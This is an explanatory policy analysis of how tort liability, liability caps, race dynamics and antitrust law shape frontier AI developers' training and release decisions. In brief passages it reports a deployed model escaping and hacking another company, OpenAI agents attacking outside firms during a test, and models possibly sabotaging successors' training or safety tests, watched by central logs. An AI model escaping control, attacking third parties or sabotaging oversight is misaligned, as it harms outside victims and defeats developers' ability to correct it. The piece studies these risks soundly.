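# Does the risk of catastrophic liability affect how fast frontier AI developers train and release models?

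## What liability do frontier AI developers face, and why does the effect of a cap depend on their behaviour?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone injured by such a company's carelessness can sue it for damages, even if they aren't a customer. Most of these claims are small compared with the company's income. But a model could contribute to a disaster that kills thousands of people, and the damages might then exceed the company's value. It is an open question whether this remote possibility affects how fast developers train and release models, and the case for or against a cap on liability depends on the answer.

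A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a company must pay for one event. If developers give remote catastrophes no weight when they plan, a cap mostly affects who compensates the victims, who may not be fully compensated, and training and release continue at the same pace. But if a developer does consider its liability, a cap can also affect its speed. For example, it might hold a model back for three months of extra testing partly to reduce the damages it expects to pay. With a cap, those three months save the company less money, so it has less reason to delay release.

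Liability risk may affect scaling and release decisions differently. Scaling decisions cover how much computing power to buy and how large a model to train, and developers often make them before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Release decisions cover when to offer the finished model, to whom, and with what safeguards. A company lawyer can point to a particular danger much more easily at release than when the company is signing a contract for chips. Evidence that legal risk had delayed a launch would therefore not show that it had made anyone train a smaller model.

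### What a court would ask after a disaster

Suppose a developer releases a model, and a man with some laboratory training uses it to work out how to grow and spread a dangerous virus, which he could not have worked out alone. Four thousand people die, and their families sue the developer.

They would rely on tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they do to others, with or without a contract between them. In the United States, judges have made most of this law, and it varies by state. Under the default rule, negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the deaths. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for harm it caused no matter how careful it had been.

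Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an article by a Yale law professor. To prove negligence, the families might show that the developer never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, or left out filters that its rivals used. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of carelessness. The families could also argue for strict liability by claiming that releasing such a model is an "abnormally dangerous activity", like storing explosives in a town. That argument would probably fail, because courts rarely add activities to this category and seldom apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object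 once it has left the maker's possession.

Liability is harder to establish when an attacker misuses a model, because the developer will argue that the attacker, not the company, killed the victims. Courts now tend to accept that defence only where the developer could not have foreseen the misuse, and it would be awkward for a company that has warned the public about biological attacks to call one unforeseeable. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect some courts to hear such suits and others to refuse them, much as states have split over whether gun makers should be liable for mass shootings.

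The families must also prove causation. If the developer's fault was to skip a test, they must show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard that stopped this attacker. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this will defeat many claims against AI developers and argues for strict liability partly for that reason. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good one, but it depends on judges being willing to extend that reasoning to AI. Proof also depends on how the developer releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can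 keep logs of what the attacker typed. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, the families may never prove which model he used, so the developer can face less legal risk even though this form of release is more dangerous.

Product liability offers the families another route, if an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that courts mostly did not treat software as a product when it was not built into a physical object. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida ruled that Character Technologies' chatbot was a product, in a case over a teenager's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one judge's view at an early stage of a case, and no state court has clearly resolved the question for software generally. Product liability is also less strict in practice than in name, because one common test has the jury weigh the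 design's risks against its benefits and against safer alternatives, which is close to asking whether the company was careful.

Product liability covers only goods that someone has sold or distributed. If a thief steals the model, or if it does harm while the developer is using it in-house, only negligence clearly applies. Ramakrishnan cites an incident in which an internally deployed model escaped and hacked into another company. This gap in product liability matters for scaling in particular, because a developer can incur liability by training and using a powerful model that it never releases.

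Product liability is clearer in the European Union, where the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer must pay for death, injury or property damage caused by a defective product, without any proof of carelessness. A court may presume the defect or the causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The 1985 directive it replaces let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million, but the new directive drops that option. National law still governs claims based on fault, since the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

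### Ordinary claims and the catastrophic one

American courts already have smaller cases that resemble the virus example. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and seven suits against OpenAI followed in April. The families allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to tell the authorities, and that ChatGPT was a defective product because it neither challenged her nor steered her towards help (Michigan Public, 2026). The plaintiffs also sued Sam Altman, the chief executive (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). In September students, teachers and others who had been present filed thirty more complaints (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Those complaints took the total against the company past fifty (Dupré,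 *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026).

In a similar case, over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in litigation over the same attack has told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company from liability. Rulings on these points would give the virus families a much better idea of their chances.

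They would be much weaker evidence of whether a developer worries about the virus case in advance. Suits over suicides and shootings are frequent enough that a company can settle them, estimate next year's costs and change its product in response, and any company would take them seriously. There are no past claims for four thousand deaths to estimate from, and the managers who approve a release may reasonably expect never to see one. A cap on catastrophic liability, set in the billions, would not affect the ordinary suits. So a developer might respond promptly to every claim it receives and still ignore the only kind that a cap would limit.

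### When the damages exceed the company's means

A company that owes $200 billion in damages but owns only $5 billion can pay only $5 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it pays nothing more for losses beyond its means. Judges may reduce the amount further, as they sometimes limit liability when they think "enormous" damages are unfair or socially undesirable.

The effect on safety spending can be large. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that can choose between increasingly expensive safety regimes for a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The table uses these figures to add the cost of each regime to the developer's expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount it would pay. It assumes strict liability, so the developer always owes damages if the disaster happens.

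| Safety regime | Price | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost if the developer could pay in full | Total expected cost if it can pay only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

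A developer that could pay damages in full would choose the comprehensive regime, but the developer with $5 billion does best under the basic regime, which carries ten times the risk.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here than strict liability, because a developer that convinces a jury it took reasonable care owes nothing. On these numbers, the argument holds for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If the advanced regime were certain to count as reasonable care, it would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic one. The comprehensive regime would still cost $200 million even if the developer were certain to win in court, so a purely self-interested developer would not choose it.

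A legal cap works the same way. A $5 billion cap on a company that could have paid $200 billion moves it from the fourth column of the table to the fifth. A $300 billion cap on a company worth $5 billion changes nothing, because bankruptcy already sets a lower limit. A cap can therefore affect behaviour only if the developer takes catastrophic debts into account and could have paid more than the cap. The leading developers differ widely in how much they could pay, since Google's parent company has far more money than a young firm dependent on investors.

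### Careful or slow?

Economists who study liability distinguish care, meaning how safely someone does something, from activity level, meaning how much of it they do. In the usual example of driving, keeping to the speed limit is care. Taking a long scenic route to the grocery store raises the activity level and the danger to pedestrians, but no court would call the extra miles negligent. For an AI developer, filters and tests are care, while the size of the next model and its launch date look more like activity level.

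On the textbook view, negligence law only encourages people to take care, and strict liability is needed to discourage them from doing too much of a risky activity. Weil applies this to AI, arguing that if nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court can't blame the developer for omitting a precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees and seems to have the stronger legal argument, because releasing a model that carries a large known risk can itself be careless. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

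But the drug case concerns a product that should never have reached the market. The decisions that set the pace of AI are usually smaller, such as whether to release a model in March or June, or whether to train it with three times as much computing power. A jury is unlikely to find that a launch was negligent in March but would have been reasonable in June, unless something specific, such as a test, would have happened in between. Negligence law therefore probably slows developers mainly through precautions that take time. Very large liabilities may work differently. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) suggests that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

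### The nuclear model

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the US nuclear industry must pay the public after a reactor accident. The Act is the model for Trout's and other proposals to cap AI liability, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for a US nuclear accident. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that the market offers. If damages exceed that, every large reactor in the country contributes equally, no matter whose reactor failed. The limit is about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in all. A 5% surcharge can raise the contribution to $165.9 million per reactor and the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress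 decides whether to provide more. The 95 reactors are one closed Californian unit that remains in the pool and 94 operating reactors, a number that the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still gave in August 2026. Much of Europe has a comparable arrangement under the Paris Convention, with smaller sums. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states jointly.

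In return for the cap, the reactor's owner takes on all the liability, even where a supplier was at fault, an arrangement called channelling. After a severe release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. Under a similar law for AI, the families in the virus example would have one defendant to sue and little need to prove carelessness, but their compensation could not exceed a fixed sum.

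No American nuclear accident has come near the ceiling. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But damages from Fukushima have passed $90 billion, and liability for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion.

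The owner of the failed reactor would pay much less than any of these totals. All reactors contribute equally to the common layer, so the owner owes at most $165.9 million per reactor, in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year. Insurance for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year on average. The owner would also lose a very valuable plant, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful than the liability.

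The Congressional Research Service describes the liability limits as crucial to the birth of commercial nuclear power, and the industry still considers them a precondition for building new reactors. This is some evidence that companies consider unlikely but catastrophic liabilities before they enter a business, though an industry that benefits from a cap has an incentive to call it essential. AI developers did not wait for a cap. Ramakrishnan reports that they and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. They may be ignoring the liability, or they may have considered it and decided that the potential gains are larger.

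## How do developers decide how much to train and when to release, and how much do rivals matter?

A developer makes much of its scaling decision years before it trains a model, when it signs contracts for chips and data centres. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company had to describe them to investors before selling shares to the public. In an amended filing of November 2026, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest by 2045. Counts based on the original October filing are lower: *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion including leased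 chips, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. It may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said the company therefore plans around a pessimistic forecast of its growth, near the 10th percentile. These calculations concern demand and competition, though liability could also affect them.

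Once Anthropic has signed a contract for computing capacity, liability can affect the scale of its training much less. It owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so leaving chips idle saves little. If a company lawyer warned in 2028 that the next model was too dangerous to train, cancelling it would reduce Anthropic's expected liability, but the company would still owe much of the money for the chips and would lose a product that was supposed to help pay for them. In the filing, Anthropic told investors: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

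Anthropic's computing contracts leave it some flexibility. One with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, lets either side leave at 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The contracts fix how much computing power Anthropic buys, but Anthropic decides how to use it. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A developer worried about a particular training run could make it smaller and sell more of the capacity to customers, if they wanted it.

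### From training to release

Developers' published safety frameworks apply later, when a company can test a model or predict its abilities. In these largely voluntary documents, a developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and says how it will respond to them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Only Critical models also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them, so most models could be trained without reaching a limit. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking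 abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company instead publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it believes the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

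A developer may use a new model inside the company long before customers see it. Anthropic's policy treats heavy internal use as a separate danger, because a model could sabotage the training of its successors or the tests of their safety. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reviews a written safety argument before releasing a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels, and before using a model on a large scale in-house if it could greatly accelerate AI research.

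At OpenAI, staff report on what a new model can do and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI says a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports and recommends whether to release the model, and the company's leaders then decide. At Anthropic, under the policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

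A developer can release a model in stages. It might begin with a few trusted customers, keep stricter filters for everyone else, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 the US government made OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls.

These procedures address the law mainly as regulation. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules, and Anthropic also covers such rules in separate documents. The tests for release concern harm to the public. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that remains after safeguards, and Anthropic compares risks with benefits to the world. Neither test includes the damages the company might owe.

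That is only weak evidence that nobody asks. Lawyers advise developers in confidence, and a developer would be unwise to publish an estimate of the damages its product might cause, because a victim's lawyer could show it to a jury.

### Why a race can lower safety

A developer that delays a model also has to consider what its competitors will do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses this problem with a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

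Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort that could have gone into speed, so a team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI turns out safe, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe victory depends on what the paper calls enmity. At zero enmity, the teams don't mind who wins, so they can all choose full safety. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

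Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, each knows the other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. The trailing team gains nothing by losing, so it would cut its safety to zero for a chance of winning. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore about 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, that level rises to 0.4, because the trailing team would rather lose than win by building something very dangerous. With full information, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

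This is why closer competition is more dangerous. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, because the best team is then likely to have a rival close behind. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Two such teams take more care if neither knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that can't see how far behind it is doesn't know that it must cut safety to zero to catch up.

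The model leaves out a lot. It has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release several AI models a year and can learn from accidents. In the model, safety only slows a team down, although real customers may pay more for an AI model they trust. The teams also can't make agreements, and they face no regulators or courts.

### Adding liability to the race

Suppose we add a simple form of liability to the model, in which a winner whose AI causes a disaster must pay damages worth 1, as much as it would have gained from a safe victory. For the two teams with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, a team with a safety level below 0.5 would now expect a net loss from winning, so it would rather lose the race.

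If both teams are liable, the trailing team won't choose a safety level below 0.5. The leader can then choose almost 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%. If only the leader is liable, it won't go below 0.5, but the less skilful trailing team can win with a safety level just under 0.3, so the chance of disaster is still about 70%.

So a cost can make the whole race safer if it falls on every rival, but mostly changes who wins if it falls on the leader alone. If only the trailing team is liable, the chance of disaster is again about 30%, because the leader was cutting safety only to stay ahead of that team. All these figures hold only if the teams take the damages fully into account when they choose, and it is uncertain whether real developers would.

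American tort law in principle applies to every developer whose model injures people in the United States, but it puts less pressure on start-ups, which have less to lose than Google, and on companies that are harder to connect to a particular crime because they publish their models for download. If the developers with the least to lose are close behind the richest ones, liability may do less for safety than it would if all of them had similar amounts to lose.

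Foreign rivals make this problem worse. A Chinese developer with few American assets could ignore an American court's judgment, much like the trailing team that owes no damages. Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies overtake American ones after the US government fails to restrict Chinese access to computing power. Liability that slowed only American companies could also help Chinese ones catch up.

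But slowing American companies might slow Chinese ones too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the American models Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. This only weakens the objection, because a company that relies partly on copying can still narrow the gap when the leader slows down.

### Have rivals changed real decisions?

All three developers account for rivals in their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that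 its use of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a distinction between what it will do alone and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It said that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are following the same standards.

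OpenAI's clause lets it do less on safety when a rival is careless, and Anthropic's commits it to do more when its rivals are careful. Both clauses make the developer's level of safety depend on its competitors', much as in the race model. The clauses give permission in advance, but they do not prove that either company has released a model sooner because of a rival.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

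A month before the October filing, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down together, improving their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside companies during a test in July. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

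Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did, but did not promise to slow down alone.

Amodei's emphasis on joint action is some evidence about motives, and it fits a fear of global catastrophe better than a fear of liability. A company that feared liability would have a reason to slow down alone, since safer models would reduce what it might owe whatever its rivals did, but one that feared a global catastrophe would gain much less by slowing alone, because a rival could still cause it. His emphasis also fits an ordinary fear of losing customers, and a company could have all three worries at once.

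Amodei's call for restraint may also have served Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when he made it. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead, so Amodei's essay is weak evidence of how much business Anthropic would give up for safety.

### The antitrust obstacle

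An agreement to slow down could lead to lawsuits. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts generally condemn the agreement without considering its justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a coordinated pause this way.

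The antitrust risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone finds a solution. If each company decides whether to stop, there is little antitrust risk but also little assurance that any of them will. A signed agreement with monitoring and penalties would be more effective, but it would give a plaintiff written proof that competitors had agreed to hold back their products. Contracts between each developer and a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

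A safety motive may not help. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering could endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's chief lawyer must still decide whether to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

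The first such suit came within days of Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had replied that his company would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

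Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for exempting the companies from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether they were sincere in asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented arguments for and against the view that existing law already leaves enough room for real safety cooperation.

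A statute could avoid most of the problem. Felstead notes that if Congress required every developer to stop at a stated level of danger, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed a similar law, which would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. Like liability that applies to everyone, such a law would slow a company's American rivals as well as the company. It would also apply before a disaster, and a developer couldn't escape it by having too little money to pay damages.

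For now, American law may discourage developers from agreeing with rivals to delay more than it discourages them from rushing. Developers can be sued as soon as they agree to slow down, as the September case shows, but they face catastrophic liability for moving too fast only if a catastrophe happens.

### Developers that held back alone

Developers have sometimes paused alone despite competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies during the July 2026 test, and that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards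 for success) while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework.

This is important evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that no developer will stop because any that does will lose. It also shows that a company can postpone a very large training run despite the pressure to use its computing power. An earlier appeal, a 2023 open letter signed by tens of thousands of people, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, but none did.

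OpenAI may have considered its legal position when it stopped, since the companies its agents attacked could have sued. But it was responding to an accident that had already happened, with known victims and a fault it could try to fix. A developer considering a catastrophe that may never occur is under much less pressure to accept the same delay.

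## How much delay would expected liability buy, and what would a cap take away?

Imagine a developer that has finished training a model and can either release it now or spend three more months testing it. If the company cared only about money and calculated correctly, it would wait whenever this was true:

(fall in the chance of a disaster) × (chance of having to pay) × (amount it would pay) > (cost of waiting)

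The left side is the reduction in expected liability. Its first term is how much waiting reduces the danger, so the company has no reason to delay even a very dangerous model if it would be just as dangerous in three months. The chance of having to pay accounts for anything that could defeat the victims' claims in court, such as a failure to prove causation. The amount is the smallest of the damage, what the company can afford to pay, and any legal cap. The cost of waiting includes lost sales and any customers permanently lost to rivals.

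Damages also arrive later than lost sales, so the company should discount them. At 10% a year, a payment of $1 billion due in five years is worth $621 million today.

### An invented example

Suppose the three months of testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 0.3%. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the victims would have a 50% chance of winning their case, and the developer could pay at most $500 billion. All these numbers are invented.

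Waiting is worth $2 billion to society, which is 0.2% of $1 trillion. It saves the developer only a quarter of that, $500 million, because the victims might lose in court and the company could pay only half of what it owed. A cap of $15 billion, close to the limit for the American nuclear industry, would reduce the developer's saving to $15 million.

So the cap changes the decision only if waiting would cost between $15 million and $500 million. If waiting would cost less, the developer waits even with the cap. If it would cost more, say $3 billion, the developer releases the model now with or without the cap. A $1 billion delay would be worth it for society, but the developer would not choose it even without a cap. If the damages would come five years later, discounting lowers the range to between about $9 million and $310 million.

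The cost of a real delay is hard to estimate and could fall inside or outside the undiscounted range. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $8 billion a quarter. If a three-month delay lost the company 5% of one quarter's revenue, it would cost $400 million, which is inside the range. A 10% loss would cost $800 million, which is outside it. These figures are rough because the company would save the expense of serving the missing customers but might lose some of them for years. Liability could more easily justify a two-week test, if two weeks were enough to remove much of the risk.

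The size of the disaster also affects the developer much less than it affects the public. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The table uses these amounts in the example and keeps everything else the same.

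| Damage | Value of the delay to society | Saving to the developer without a cap | Saving to the developer with a $15 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $125 billion | $250 million | $125 million | $15 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $500 million | $15 million |
| $16 trillion | $32 billion | $500 million | $15 million |

Without a cap, the developer has a financial reason to prevent further damage until the total reaches $500 billion, when the developer runs out of money. The $15 billion cap removes that reason for any damage beyond that amount, so the developer would pay the same for a hurricane-sized disaster as for a pandemic.

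The example keeps the victims' chance of winning at 50%, but under negligence law the extra tests might also help the developer in court. If the tests cut that chance to 20%, waiting would save the developer $950 million without a cap and $28.5 million with one. This would give the developer a much stronger reason to wait, but only if a jury would regard the tests as part of reasonable care. Holding the model back for three months without testing it would not help the developer in court.

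### A manager who treats the risk as zero

Now suppose the manager who approves releases treats a 0.5% chance as zero. She sees no savings from waiting, so she releases the model as soon as delay costs anything, with or without a cap.

She would also see no benefit in three months of tests if she took a 0.5% risk seriously but couldn't tell it from a 0.3% risk, although she might then refuse to release the model at all. Her decision about the delay depends on how much safer she believes it would make the model. If she thinks it would cut the risk by 0.02 percentage points, the cap changes her decision for delays costing between $1.5 million and $50 million. If she thinks the cut is 2 points, the range is $150 million to $5 billion.

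A cap would therefore do most to speed up a developer whose managers believed that they could greatly reduce the risk by waiting.

### Choosing how large a model to train

Liability has even less influence on how large a model a developer decides to train. Suppose the same company chooses between two model sizes two years before release, and the larger model would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of the $1 trillion disaster. Assume the company expects to remove half of that extra risk by testing the larger model later and holding it back if necessary. Any damages would now be seven years away.

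With these invented numbers, choosing the smaller model reduces expected liability by about $128 million in today's money, or about $4 million with the $15 billion cap. The cap would change the company's choice only if the larger model were worth between $4 million and $128 million more to it than the smaller one. Developers sign computing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, so a difference that small would rarely determine which model they choose. Uncapped liability would outweigh $5 billion of extra profit only if the larger model raised the chance of disaster by about 8 percentage points or more.

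A developer may have good reasons to believe that a much larger model would be that dangerous. But it would have to believe this before it had a model to test, and also expect its later safeguards to fail about half the time.

### What a company does about debts it cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models how people and companies behave when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. In the model, spending more on care makes an accident less likely, and society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm is as low as possible. Someone who must always pay for accidents, but has too little money to cover the harm, instead minimizes the cost of care plus their own wealth multiplied by the chance of an accident. They spend too little on care, and below some level of wealth they spend nothing.

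They also do too much of the risky activity. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company should build the plant only if the benefit exceeds the cost of care plus all the expected harm. But it counts only the harm it could pay for, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without.

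Negligence law reduces the first problem, even for people who could not pay for all the harm, but not the second. A developer might run every test a court would expect and still train and release models faster than it would if it had to pay for every accident.

Shavell (2005) cautions that his later model of the problem concerns individuals, though he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, provides some evidence that they do, reporting that studies of environmental damage have found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect among companies.

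Trout also considers which AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Google's parent company, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, that most AI start-ups would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money. He put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but it earned eight times that in the first six months of 2026. Because Anthropic is now much richer, a cap could remove more of its incentive to be careful than it could have in 2025.

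Friedman would extend liability instead, making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. In the example, rivals would owe the remaining $500 billion. The developer would gain no more from waiting than before, since it still could not lose more than it had. But its rivals would together save another $500 million in expected liability if it waited, so they would have a reason to watch it and press for the tests. Friedman hopes they would agree on common safety practices, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this.

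### Why extinction creates no liability

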